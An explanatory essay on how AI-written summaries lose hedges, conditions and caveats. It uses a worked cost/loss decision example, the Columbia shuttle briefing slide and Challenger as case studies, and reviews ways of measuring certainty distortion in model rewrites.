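# Do AI summaries hide the uncertainty that high-stakes decisions depend on?

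## What summaries do to uncertainty, and when it matters

AI summaries, which are written by language models, condense scientific articles, news, medical reports and other documents. These documents usually contain caveats, which limit their claims. A summary that omits the caveats can mislead even if every fact in it is correct. Some caveats are hedges, which are words such as "may", "suggests" or "cannot be excluded" that make a claim less certain. Others are conditions that limit where a claim holds, such as the patients in a trial or the temperatures in a test. A caveat can also be a plain statement that some evidence is missing.

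The problem is older than AI. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons that drew on secret intelligence assessments, which warned about the limits of the intelligence. After the invasion of Iraq, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, found no deliberate distortion in the dossier, but said its failure to convey the warnings clearly was a serious weakness (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*).

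A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. It learns from a very large body of writing to compute a probability for each possible next piece, given the text so far. The user supplies a prompt, which for a summary usually contains an instruction and the document. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each piece. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable one. At temperature 1, it draws at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a summary with "may" in one run and without it in the next.

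Researchers set the temperature to suit their purpose. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied how models reword scientific and medical text, and mostly used temperature 1 because it resembles ordinary use. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, used temperature 0 for model judges (language models that grade other models' text) so that the grades would vary less. A low temperature makes output more repeatable but does not make it correct.

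### Five ways a summary loses uncertainty

Suppose an engineer must decide whether to inspect a pump before starting it on a winter morning, and has only a summary of a test report to go on. The report, invented for this purpose, contains the following paragraph:

> None of the 160 new seals tested at room temperature leaked, but 2 of the 40 new seals tested below 5 °C did. The results suggest that cold may harden the rubber. There are no data on seals with more than a year of service.

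The simplest way a summary can lose uncertainty is by deleting a hedge. If someone only suspects that cold hardens the rubber, a summary that says "Cold hardens the rubber" presents the suspicion as a finding. Belem and colleagues use the term "certainty distortion" for a change in how certain a claim sounds after a rewrite meant to preserve its meaning. When the claim sounds more certain than the original, they call it "certainty inflation". In one of their examples, a real radiology report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but a model's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD outright. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the disease too early.

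A summary that keeps every hedge can do as much damage by deleting a condition. "Of 200 new seals tested, 2 leaked" is true, but it combines the warm and cold tests, so the engineer infers a leak rate of 1% when the report implies 5% for a cold start. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of ways to detect errors in model output, gives a financial example in which adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% in one quarter among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region, and a summariser might report the 12% as if it applied everywhere.

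A summary can also replace numbers with a generic claim, an unquantified statement about a whole category. Of the 40 seals, 38 withstood the cold and 2 leaked. A summary could read "The seals withstand cold" or "The seals leak in the cold." Both are acceptable in ordinary English, but they suggest opposite conclusions to the engineer, and neither includes the 5% leak rate.

Sometimes a summary keeps the caveat but puts it where few people will read it. The sentence about older seals, for example, might move to a note on the last page. A check that only compared the content of the two documents would find nothing missing. Placement affects models too. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it worked from the abstract than from the discussion section.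 A model that can reach only the abstract therefore starts from a version that has already lost some of the caution. The study covered one model and one publisher's journals, so it shows that this can happen, but not how common it is.

Finally, a headline can contradict the detail beneath it. The headline "Seals pass cold tests" will misinform a hurried reader even if the paragraph below it correctly reports 2 leaks in 40. The next section describes a well-known case, the slide that NASA managers saw during the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia.

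Summaries are usually judged on faithfulness, or how well the source supports what they say. A narrow check only tests whether the source supports each statement in the summary. "Of 200 new seals tested, 2 leaked" passes because its fault is what it leaves out. In one broader check, Sheth and colleagues had a language model write thirty questions for judging summaries. These cover missing hedges, missing conditions, exaggerated scope and changes in the prominence of key points, but none concerns what a reader would do after reading the summary.

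### Likelihood and confidence

The seal report contains two kinds of uncertainty, and a summary can keep one while losing the other. Likelihood is how probable an event is, which for a leak in the cold is about 5%. Confidence is how good the evidence for that estimate is, and here it is modest because the evidence comes from only forty seals, none of them old.

Van der Bles and colleagues similarly distinguish direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the underlying knowledge. Someone who has flipped a coin and covered it gives heads a probability of one half. If they got the coin from a suspected trickster, it might have two heads, so they now doubt their grounds for saying "one half".

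Bodies that advise governments have rules that separate confidence from likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells the UN climate panel's authors to grade confidence in five steps, from "very low" to "very high", according to the evidence and the degree of agreement. Authors grade likelihood on a separate scale and must not treat a confidence level as a probability. *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US intelligence agencies, also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

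The two likelihood scales define the same words differently. "Likely" means 66–100% in a climate report and 55–80% in an intelligence report, while "unlikely" means 0–33% in the first and 20–45% in the second. A summary that copies one of these words without its scale leaves out part of what the word meant in the report.

In practice the distinction is less clear than the rules suggest. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence staff, called likelihood and confidence "separate but not separable". In its example, it is sensible to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow, but nonsense to say with low confidence that Sylvania almost certainly will, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. The paper reported that senior officials had trouble with assessments that put both judgements in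 one sentence, and it raised the question of whether the agencies should use confidence levels at all.

That dispute is about labels, and a reader still needs to know both how probable something is and how good the evidence for that probability is. Confusing the strength of evidence with other quantities leads to mistakes. Van der Bles and colleagues cite the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans". The category reflects the strength of the evidence for a link to cancer, not the size of the risk, so a summary that presented bacon as being as dangerous as smoking would be wrong.

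### The source's uncertainty, the model's uncertainty and calibration

Much research on uncertainty in AI concerns a model's uncertainty about its own answer rather than uncertainty in a source document. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call a model uncertain if it would probably give a conflicting answer when asked again. They want the model's wording to match that internal state, and call this goal "faithful uncertainty". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores the match on a scale where 0.5 means the wording bears no relation to the model's internal confidence and 1 means perfect alignment. In these works "faithful" means true to the model's state, whereas in summarisation it means supported by the source document.

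Doubt expressed in a source and a model's uncertainty about what the source says can each occur without the other. A model might give the same account of the seal report in all of a hundred runs, and a good summary would still include "may harden the rubber", because the engineers who ran the tests were unsure. If a smudge on the scanned page makes it unclear whether 2 seals leaked or 7, the summary should flag the number, even though the engineers had no doubt about their count.

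A third consideration is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. An engineer who gives each of many seals a 5% chance of leaking is well calibrated if about 5% of them leak. Checking this requires data on outcomes, so nobody can do it just by comparing a summary with its source. A faithful summary of a badly calibrated forecast will repeat its inaccurate probabilities.

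Good calibration can also be useless to a reader with one decision to make. Yona and colleagues describe a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A standard line at the foot of every summary saying that findings may be uncertain has the same defect, because it doesn't distinguish the claim about hardened rubber, which is a guess, from the count of leaks.

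### A test for harmful omission

Every summary omits something, so an omission alone doesn't prove that a summary is faulty. A caveat is decision-relevant if removing it would change what a reasonable reader chooses to do. Medicine has a similar standard for diagnostic tests. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that a test is worth doing only if its result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient.

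For simple choices, arithmetic can settle whether it would. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) sets out the rule for users of weather forecasts, and it also applies to the pump. Let C be the cost of an inspection and L the loss if the pump fails, and assume that an inspection always prevents the failure. Inspecting then costs C, while skipping the inspection costs pL on average, where p is the probability that the pump fails without it. Inspection is the cheaper choice when pL exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/L.

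If an inspection costs C = 2 and a failure, here a leak, costs L = 100, in any unit of money, the threshold for inspecting is a 2% chance of failure. The full report implies a 5% chance in the cold, so skipping the inspection costs 5 on average and the engineer should inspect. The summary with "2 of 200" implies a 1% chance, which makes the average cost of skipping look like 1, so the engineer skips. The real average cost is still 5, so omitting the cold condition adds an expected cost of 3. If the inspection costs 10, the threshold rises to 10% and the engineer skips with either figure, so the omission doesn't affect the decision.

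| Inspection cost C (L = 100) | Threshold C/L | Choice at 5% (report) | Choice at 1% (summary) | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | Inspect | Skip | 3 |
| 10 | 10% | Skip | Skip | 0 |

In this model, omitting a caveat does harm only when it moves the probability from one side of C/L to the other. The expected extra cost is then the difference between pL and C, where p is the probability implied by the source. A summary can also do harm by overstating the risk. If the report had implied 1% and the summary 5%, the engineer with the cheap inspection would have spent 2 to avoid an average loss of 1.

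The rule also explains why high stakes make small uncertainties important. When L is much larger than C, the threshold is low, so even a remote possibility can justify action. Mastrandrea and colleagues urged climate authors to report on unlikely outcomes for a similar reason, because these can have severe or irreversible effects. In medicine, some thresholds are low and others are high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want to be nearly certain first. If a summary turns "possible malaria" into "malaria", the patient may well get the same drug, but turning "possible tumour" into "tumour" could lead a doctor to treat when the probability in the original report was below the threshold.

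The person or program writing a summary seldom knows the reader's threshold. Palmer and Richardson show why that can matter. For rainfall over Europe in the summer of 2014, they compared a single detailed forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread yields a probability. Users with very high or very low ratios of C to L would have done better to ignore the single forecast and go by how often it normally rains. The ensemble was more valuable than the single forecast at every ratio. Weather forecasts are not summaries, but a summary that reduces a probability to a flat statement leaves its readers in a similar position to users of the single forecast, and those with extreme thresholds have the most to lose.

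A different test doesn't require knowing the reader. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) grades omissions by how much they change the takeaway, from 1 ("reasonable compression") to 5 ("fundamentally misleading"). At level 2, restoring the missing detail would leave the takeaway largely unchanged. By level 5, the takeaway needs replacing, even if no statement directly contradicts the source. The scale is practical for research because graders can apply it to any document, but it can underrate the omission in the pump example. The takeaway from "2 of 200" is that leaks are rare, and at 5% they are still fairly rare, so a grader might reasonably choose level 2 even though the omission reverses the decision for an engineer with a threshold of 2%.

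The threshold rule assumes that a precaution removes the whole loss, but precautions often only reduce it. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a US weather agency page, handles this case by adding a "mitigated loss". If an inspection prevented only half the expected damage, the threshold for the cheap inspection would double to 4%, and the engineer's mistake would cost 0.5 instead of 3.

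The rule also takes p as given, ignoring how uncertain the estimate is. With 2 leaks in 40 tests, a standard 95% interval for the true leak rate runs from about 0.6% to 17%, which includes the 2% threshold. An engineer who knew that might test more seals before deciding, if time allowed. And if the pump has been running for five years, the 5% does not apply to its seals. The engineer would learn this only from the report's last sentence, about missing data.

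## What the shuttle accident investigations found about slides

In January 2003, engineers working for NASA had to judge whether a piece of foam had damaged the space shuttle Columbia too badly for it to return safely. Their test data did not cover this case. They knew that and noted it in the last line of a slide. On 1 February, the shuttle broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

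The slide is now a well-known example of a buried warning. The main source is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which reprints the slide along with e-mails, log entries and meeting transcripts. Readers can use these to trace the warning from the engineers to the managers and to check how much the slide was to blame.

### The foam strike and the damage model

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Tiles shielded the underside of the wing from heat, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, shielded its leading edge. The foam made a hole in one of these panels. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

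Nobody knew about the hole during the flight. Photo analysts spotted the strike on the second day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact, so the Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, had to estimate the damage by calculation. Their main tool was Crater, a formula that estimates how deep a projectile will penetrate a tile from the projectile's size, density and speed and the tile's strength and density. Engineers normally used it for small debris, mostly ice from the fuel tank.

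Tests had validated Crater only for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The team's larger estimate for the foam was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The Board later settled on about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times that volume. The foam's speed was within Crater's limits, but the diameter the team entered was three times the maximum.

In the tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made, so engineers called it "conservative", meaning that its errors were on the safe side. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that this held only within the tested limits. Nobody knew how accurate the formula was beyond those limits.

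Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which could have let heat burn through the airframe. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overpredicted damage in the tests and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer. A similar formula for the carbon panels, calibrated with ice, predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the team reasoned that foam would not get through because it is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uneasy about this, but nobody analysed the panels further. In both cases the engineers used their judgement to override a calculation that indicated possible penetration, so much of the false reassurance existed before anyone made a slide.

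### The slide, line by line

The team presented its results on 24 January with slides from Boeing, the contractor that had run the Crater analysis. The Board devoted a page of its report to one of the slides, drawing on notes by Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information.

The slide is titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". According to Tufte, "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not the predicted damage, but a manager in a hurry would probably take the title to mean that the damage estimates for Columbia were on the safe side.

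The top bullet gives as background that the engineers had reviewed the tests behind Crater and some other data. Indented beneath it is the finding that Crater "significantly" overpredicted penetration of the tile coating, which was true of the small test pieces. After a couple of technical lines about impact speed, the slide states that soft foam needs "significant" energy to get through the hard coating, then concedes below that "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity". The reader has to work out that "it" means damage to the tiles.

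The next two lines are worrying if read slowly. Once foam gets through the coating, it can do "significant" damage, and small differences in energy can also make that damage "significant". The slide gives the limits of the evidence only after these lines: "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database". A sub-bullet lists the two volumes, 1,920 cubic inches for the foam and 3 for the test. Readers had to work out for themselves that the foam had 640 times the volume used in the test, and that this left the slide's title unsupported. Tufte suggested a different headline, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

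The slide uses "significant" or "significantly" five times, never in the statistical sense. The first use describes a margin of safety in small-scale tests, the uses in between refer to damage that could kill the crew, and the last describes a 640-fold difference between the tests and the flight. The slide also spreads 11 short sentences over six levels of hierarchy, from the title down to the smallest sub-bullet. Because indentation marks a line as subordinate, the layout placed the fact that undermined the title among the details.

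Most of the slide would pass the narrow faithfulness check described earlier, because it includes the caveat, with numbers. But the caveat's position and the title above it are misleading.

The slide also left out the damage that destroyed the shuttle. It covered only tiles, and the fatal hole was in a carbon panel, so rearranging its contents would not have filled the gap. One of Tufte's notes, as the Board reprinted it, attributes the loss of Columbia to tile damage, which is not what the Board concluded. The engineers' briefings did not deal with damage to the panels, and no manager asked about it. Still, a clearer slide would have shown that the team was using a model far outside its limits, and an alert manager might then have asked about the panels as well.

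### From forty minutes to three

The team presented the slides to the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support group for the flight. They had cut the briefing considerably to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. According to the Board, the presenters stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside its database. They concluded that their analysis, with these limits, did not show a "safety-of-flight issue", NASA's term for a threat to the vehicle or crew. Engineers who attended thought that managers took in the conclusion but paid little attention to the doubts.

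An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the Evaluation Room, summarised the briefing for the Mission Management Team, the group chaired by Linda Ham that made decisions about the flight. The item took about three minutes, and McCormack did not show the charts.

The transcript of those minutes shows that McCormack did mention uncertainty. He told the managers that one case of the analysis still had to be run, and that the tiles might have significant damage but the thermal analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He added that "there is a lot of uncertainty in all this", and named the size of the debris, where it hit and the angle. But he described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and did not say that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in its tests. The managers therefore heard about the uncertain inputs but not about the more serious problem, that the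 method might be unreliable.

Ham answered by restating the conclusion that no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace. McCormack agreed that they saw no safety issue "yet in anything that we've looked at". Ham then restated this as no issue for this mission, and McCormack said "Right." Within a few exchanges, the two had dropped the qualifications, with no slide in front of them. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes of the meeting did not mention the foam strike.

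| Stage | Form | What remained of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 24 January, 7 a.m. | 40 minutes, with slides | Doubts about the impact and about the model |
| Summary for managers, 8 a.m. meeting | 3 minutes, spoken | Doubts about the impact only |
| Evaluation Room log, 8:59 a.m. | Two sentences | The word "appears" |
| Official minutes | No entry on the strike | None |

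Two days later Rodney Rocha, NASA's co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, wrote to colleagues that Ham had probably come away thinking the analysis was finished. McCormack had told the meeting that a case was still open. It concerned the landing gear door, and Rocha called it very serious. But McCormack had mentioned it only once, aloud, in the middle of a reassuring summary, and that was evidently not enough.

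The Board described information as being "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy. People at each level shorten and simplify it, and weak signals can drop out of memos and presentations. Repetition can do similar harm, because people who restate a conclusion often enough come to treat a problem as a non-problem. The Board's main example began before Columbia's flight, in October 2002, when foam from the same part of the fuel tank hit a booster rocket during a flight by another shuttle, Atlantis. At the review before the next launch, officials justified flying largely by restating earlier assessments of foam loss. At the review before Columbia's launch, nobody discussed the Atlantis strike. While Columbia was in orbit, Ham reread the argument for flying and told her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is".

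Some of the loss came from a choice between two standard labels. At NASA, an "accepted risk" was a known threat that the agency could not eliminate but would tolerate. "Not a safety-of-flight issue" meant that there was no threat to the crew or vehicle. The Board recounts that the charts at the review after the Atlantis strike used "not a safety-of-flight issue", but officials objected and insisted on "accepted risk". By January, managers were again treating foam as something that could not endanger a flight. The two phrases look almost interchangeable to an outsider, and a summariser could easily swap them even though only "accepted risk" acknowledges a threat.

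### Was the format to blame?

Tufte thinks that slide software pushes people towards summaries like Boeing's. A slide has little room, so writers compress their sentences into ambiguous phrases. Bullets drop the connections between statements, and the heading gets more weight than it deserves. He recommends short technical reports in full sentences. Michael Miller, a psychologist at the National Defense University, argued that a list of bullets is a speaker's own notes and makes sense only while the speaker is there to fill the gaps. He made this point in a 2004 magazine article by Shane Harris, which Tufte reposted on his page *ET on Columbia Evidence (2003)*. The Boeing slides also circulated as e-mail attachments, among people who may have had no speaker to ask.

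The Board agreed with much of this. It was surprised that NASA officials gave it slides instead of technical reports at many points in its investigation, and called the habit "an illustration of the problematic methods of technical communication at NASA". By Tufte's account, the Return to Flight Task Group, a panel that assessed NASA's preparations for flying shuttles again, also denounced the use of slides for engineering work in 2005. He writes that both panels found slides unsuitable for engineering reports and judged technical reports superior, which is a stronger claim than the Board's remark. In a 2003 comment on a *New York Times* story, Tufte said more cautiously that the Board was "suggesting inherent problems with the tool".

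NASA took some of the advice, and Harris reported that by 2004 it sometimes banned slide briefings and required written reports for some technical work. Ralph Roe, one of the managers who had seen no need for pictures of Columbia's wing, later ran NASA's new safety engineering centre. He told Harris that writing things out at length adds rigour. If so, a full report makes the writer notice caveats as well as passing them on to the reader.

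The order of events weakens the case for blaming the slide. On 17 January, before any analysis had begun, shuttle managers were already sharing their belief that the strike posed no safety problem. Engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing from military cameras. On the morning of 22 January, NASA cancelled the resulting request to the Defense Department, 90 minutes after making it. On the evening of 23 January, mission control told the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Engineers did not present the slide until the next morning. According to the Board, the engineers were in an impossible position because they had to show that there was a danger before they could get the pictures they needed to show it. They discussed adding a slide to the briefing to explain why they wanted images, but dropped the idea.

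Managers also received the warning in ordinary prose. On 22 January Ham e-mailed two colleagues to ask whether they could say that foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration, began his reply with "NO" and explained that foam could cause damage that led to structural failure during re-entry. He listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. A tile expert whom the managers trusted wrote the same day that a large enough piece could lead to a burn-through that destroyed the shuttle, though he expected only minor repairs this time. The Board concluded that the key managers were asking the right question and admitted the danger, but that little follow-up occurred. These e-mails are about as close as the record comes to a test of a different format. They stated the danger bluntly and prominently in full sentences, but the pictures were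 still not taken.

One reason may be that Ham thought the answer would make no difference. She told the meeting of 21 January that the damage was not really a factor during the flight because there was not much anyone could do about it. Under the cost and loss rule from the previous section, a precaution that prevents no loss is not worth taking, so a manager who believes this has no use for a caveat, however prominent. The belief was mistaken, or at least nobody had checked it. In a study for the Board, NASA found that a rescue by Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if managers had established the damage before the seventh day of the flight. The briefing with the slide was on the ninth day, when astronauts might still have attempted a repair in orbit, which NASA rated as high risk.

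At least one later decision relied on the conclusion without its caveats. On 29 January William Readdy, a senior NASA official, discussed an offer of military pictures. He accepted it only on a low-priority basis, because the Mission Management Team had concluded that there was no safety-of-flight issue, and nobody took any pictures. By then there was little time left to act on a picture, but this is the clearest instance in the record of harm caused by the summary itself.

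Tufte's critics agree that the slide was bad but deny that PowerPoint made it bad. *Engineering by PowerPoint* (2019), from IEEE ProComm, an engineers' society for professional communication, describes a rewritten version, also in PowerPoint, by a firm called Communication Partners. The new slide has a clear conclusion in the title and again at the bottom, and presents the evidence as three experiments, each with its source, results and conclusion. It shows that the tests could not support a claim about the shuttle's safety. Annetta Cheek, a plain-language specialist at the Federal Aviation Administration, told Harris that people who read their slides aloud would do the same with note cards.

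The rewrite shows that a slide can include the caveat, but it doesn't show that many people would write one like it, especially since its makers already knew how the flight ended. Tufte largely objects to what the software encourages, while his critics say that users need to go beyond its default settings. Both positions imply that people who follow the defaults will tend to produce slides like Boeing's.

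A reasonable decision can also come with poor slides. In 2006 Tufte reviewed the public documents for an upcoming flight of the shuttle Discovery and thought NASA's decision to launch was reasonable. He then read a leaked slide deck on the fuel tank's foam and found it dreadful, with empty space equal to about 10 of its 33 slides and few units of measurement outside the back-up slides. Discovery flew and landed safely.

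The Board treated the slide as a small part of what went wrong. In the opening pages of its report, it warned against reducing a complex failure to a simple explanation and gave organisational causes as much weight as the foam. These causes included years of tight budgets, pressure to keep to a launch schedule, reliance on past success and barriers that kept engineers' concerns from reaching managers. None of the recommendations in the chapters on decision making and organisation concerns slides. One is that managers practise for emergencies with many unknowns, and another is that pictures of every shuttle in orbit become a standard requirement. Routine pictures would make it possible to inspect the wing even if a busy manager missed a caveat.

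The slide probably made it easier for managers to keep a belief they already held. The most important refusals came before the slide.

### Challenger

A critic in Design Observer (2003) complained that after Columbia, Tufte "again wants to blame bad information design". The earlier case was the loss of Challenger, which broke up soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer, feared that cold would stiffen the rings and let hot gas blow past them. The forecast was 26 to 29°F, and they advised against launching below 53°F, the calculated temperature of the rings on the flight that had come closest to disaster. NASA asked Morton Thiokol to reconsider, and the company's managers then approved the launch.

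Tufte argued that the engineers had the right theory but displayed it badly. None of their 13 charts related temperature to damage across all flights. Two flights stood out, at 53°F and 75°F. Gas had blown past the rings on both, so temperature looked unimportant. He claimed that a single scatterplot of ring damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. The argument now appears in statistics teaching materials, such as LibreTexts' *Data Visualization*.

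Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that Tufte had misread both what the engineers knew and what they were arguing. Roger Boisjoly was one of those engineers, so he had inside knowledge and a stake in the matter. The engineers had tried to get the launch temperatures for all the flights but did not have them, so they could not have drawn Tufte's plot. His damage scale also emphasised the wrong effect, erosion, when the engineers were worried about gas getting past the rings. His temperature axis mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures. On the cold-affected flight of January 1985, the rings were at 53°F and the air was at 64°F.

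Both sides of the dispute accept that the engineers at Morton Thiokol explicitly recommended against launching Challenger, and that matters more here than the dispute itself. Their managers overruled the main message rather than missing a caveat. Robison and colleagues add that the burden of proof seemed to shift, so that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unfit to fly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the same reversal 17 years later. Better charts might have helped the engineers, but Challenger is weak evidence that summaries hide uncertainty.

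### What the cases can show, and three predictions for AI

An accident investigation can trace, in the original wording, how a warning weakened from one hour to the next, but not how often this happens. NASA engineers routinely used slides, including for flights that ended safely. Foam loss was also common. According to the Board, photographs show it on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. Slides may have made every flight a little more dangerous, but because their use was routine, it cannot by itself explain why Columbia's flight ended in disaster.

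Hindsight is another problem, because everyone who has studied the Boeing slide since February 2003 has known which line mattered. The managers in January had many other lines to read, and were also dealing with a leaking water separator, a jammed camera and an overweight shuttle. No one can know what Ham would have done at the 24 January meeting if the slide had been better.

Researchers can run experiments on AI summaries by giving a model the same document hundreds of times and changing one thing at a time, or by showing different versions of a summary to different readers. The shuttle cases are most useful as a source of predictions for these experiments, and three of those predictions seem worth testing.

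**Each round of condensing loses more of the uncertainty.** On 24 January, the doubts about the model disappeared between the briefing and the managers' meeting, and the doubts about the impact disappeared between the meeting and its minutes. Any shorter text leaves something out, so a fair test compares the share of caveats lost with the share of other content lost. If a summary keeps a tenth of a report's facts but only a fiftieth of its caveats, shortening alone doesn't explain the missing caveats. It also matters whether the loss continues with each round or happens mostly in the first. The Columbia case doesn't show which, because the speaker, medium and audience all changed between steps. Experiments in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own output can hold all three constant.

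A summary can obscure a caveat by where it puts it, as well as by leaving it out. Boeing's slide included the decisive caveat but had a misleading title. If the same thing happens with AI summaries, a count of missing caveats will understate the problem. A test would need to show some readers the caveat at the top and others the same words at the bottom, then measure what they decide, since people may remember a caveat when asked but ignore it when choosing. Experiments on report formats have tried versions of this. The e-mail from Austin is a reason not to expect too much from placement alone.

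At almost every step in the Columbia record, the more reassuring version of the findings spread further. Robert Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, ran simulations of a landing with two flat tyres, in case heat had damaged the landing gear. He sent the favourable results to a wide group of colleagues, but sent the most unfavourable one only to his managers and a few selected engineers.

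The cases support this last prediction least well, because they came to light through boards of inquiry, which investigate when reassurance turns out to be wrong. When a summary exaggerates a danger and someone delays a launch unnecessarily, there is usually no inquiry. People at NASA also had reasons to prefer good news, including a launch schedule with no slack. A language model has no schedule to keep, so a similar bias toward good news in its summaries would need another explanation.

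A lean towards reassurance is also different from certainty inflation. Changing "no burn-through predicted, with large uncertainties" to "no danger" inflates certainty and reassures the reader, but changing "possible tumour" to "tumour" inflates certainty and alarms them. To distinguish the two, a test must include source documents in which the hedged claim is bad news as well as ones in which it is good news.

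## How lost uncertainty is measured

To test the shuttle predictions on AI summaries, researchers must count lost caveats across thousands of summaries, so they need a program to do it. The usual scores for grading summaries are nearly useless for this.

### Why ordinary scores miss a missing "may"

ROUGE and BLEU, two long-established scores, measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. Sheth and colleagues object that such scores capture surface overlap, not meaning. Hedges are an extreme case because one word can carry all the doubt in a sentence. For example, if the reference is "Chest X-ray shows a cloudy area in the right lower lobe, possible pneumonia" and a summary omits only "possible", it still has 12 of the 13 words. Omitting "a" instead would lower its score by the same amount.

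Newer scores are meant to compare meanings. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Belem and colleagues had language models rewrite 400 scientific findings to sound more or less certain, usually by changing two to four words. The typical similarity between a finding and its rewrite was close to 1, the maximum. They took this as evidence that the rewrites kept the meaning, but it also means that the score barely changes when certainty does. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found a similar result with BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word. On AI versions of clinical documents, BERTScore stayed between 82% and 86%, while the share of surviving findings that kept their level of uncertainty ranged from about a third to just under two-thirds.

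Counting hedge words doesn't reliably measure uncertainty, as Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025) explain in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*. The same word can express doubt in one sentence and something else in another, and a hedge may describe an earlier study instead of the present one. Many limitations contain no hedge at all, such as the pump report's "There are no data on seals with more than a year of service." Ningrum and colleagues' program looks for patterns across the whole sentence. It did better than the language models they compared it with, but was still right only about 81% of the time.

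Other researchers have trained classifiers to rate how certain a single sentence sounds. When Belem and colleagues tried these on their rewrites, the classifiers detected drops in certainty but mostly missed increases, because ordinary scientific sentences already scored near the top of the scale. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver matters in a disease, and 0.999 to one in which findings "strongly support" the same idea.

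Faithfulness checks can miss lost uncertainty, as the pump example showed. A strict check might catch an overstated claim, but it will miss a deleted caveat because it only checks the claims that remain in the summary.

### Certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues built a measure that compares the source with the rewrite directly. Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, from 0 to 1. For a source and its rewrite, the difference is

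δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

and certainty distortion (CD) is the share of pairs in which the difference is not zero:

CD = (pairs with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (all pairs)

CD-↑ is the share of pairs in which the rewrite sounds more certain than its source, CD-↓ is the share in which it sounds less certain, and CD is the sum of the two. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain, 15 sound less certain and 55 sound the same, CD is 45%, and rewrites sound more certain twice as often as they sound less certain.

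Nobody can observe c(x), so a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, estimates the difference. It receives the two texts as "Text A" and "Text B", with nothing to indicate which is the source, and chooses one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. Model judges can favour a text because of its position, so the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. If both answers pick the same text but differ in strength, the milder one counts. If they pick different texts, the pair counts as a tie. The result is a number from −2 to 2, but CD counts slight and large changes equally.

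In the tests on scientific sentences, 7% to 18% of pairs got contradictory answers. A stronger model rated half of these pairs as ties and could not resolve another third, so counting contradictory answers as ties seems reasonable.

The researchers also tested an early version of the judge on sentences rewritten to be weaker, stronger or equally certain. It identified 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. It did worse on the 100 rewrites that were supposed to be as certain as their sources. It rated 62 as ties, gave inconsistent answers on 25, and rated nine as more certain and four as less certain. The measure therefore probably finds some distortion where there is none. How much is hard to say, because three of the researchers, labelling similar pairs by hand, also agreed poorly on the supposedly equal ones.

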